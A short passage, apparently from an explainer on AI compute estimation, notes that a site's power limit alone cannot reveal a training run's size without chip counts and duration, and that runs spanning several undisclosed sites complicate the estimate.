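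To estimate the run's size from the site's power limit, an outsider needs information that power data doesn't include, such as how many chips the run used and for how long. If the run also used other sites, the limit is the combined power of all the sites involved, and developers seldom name them.
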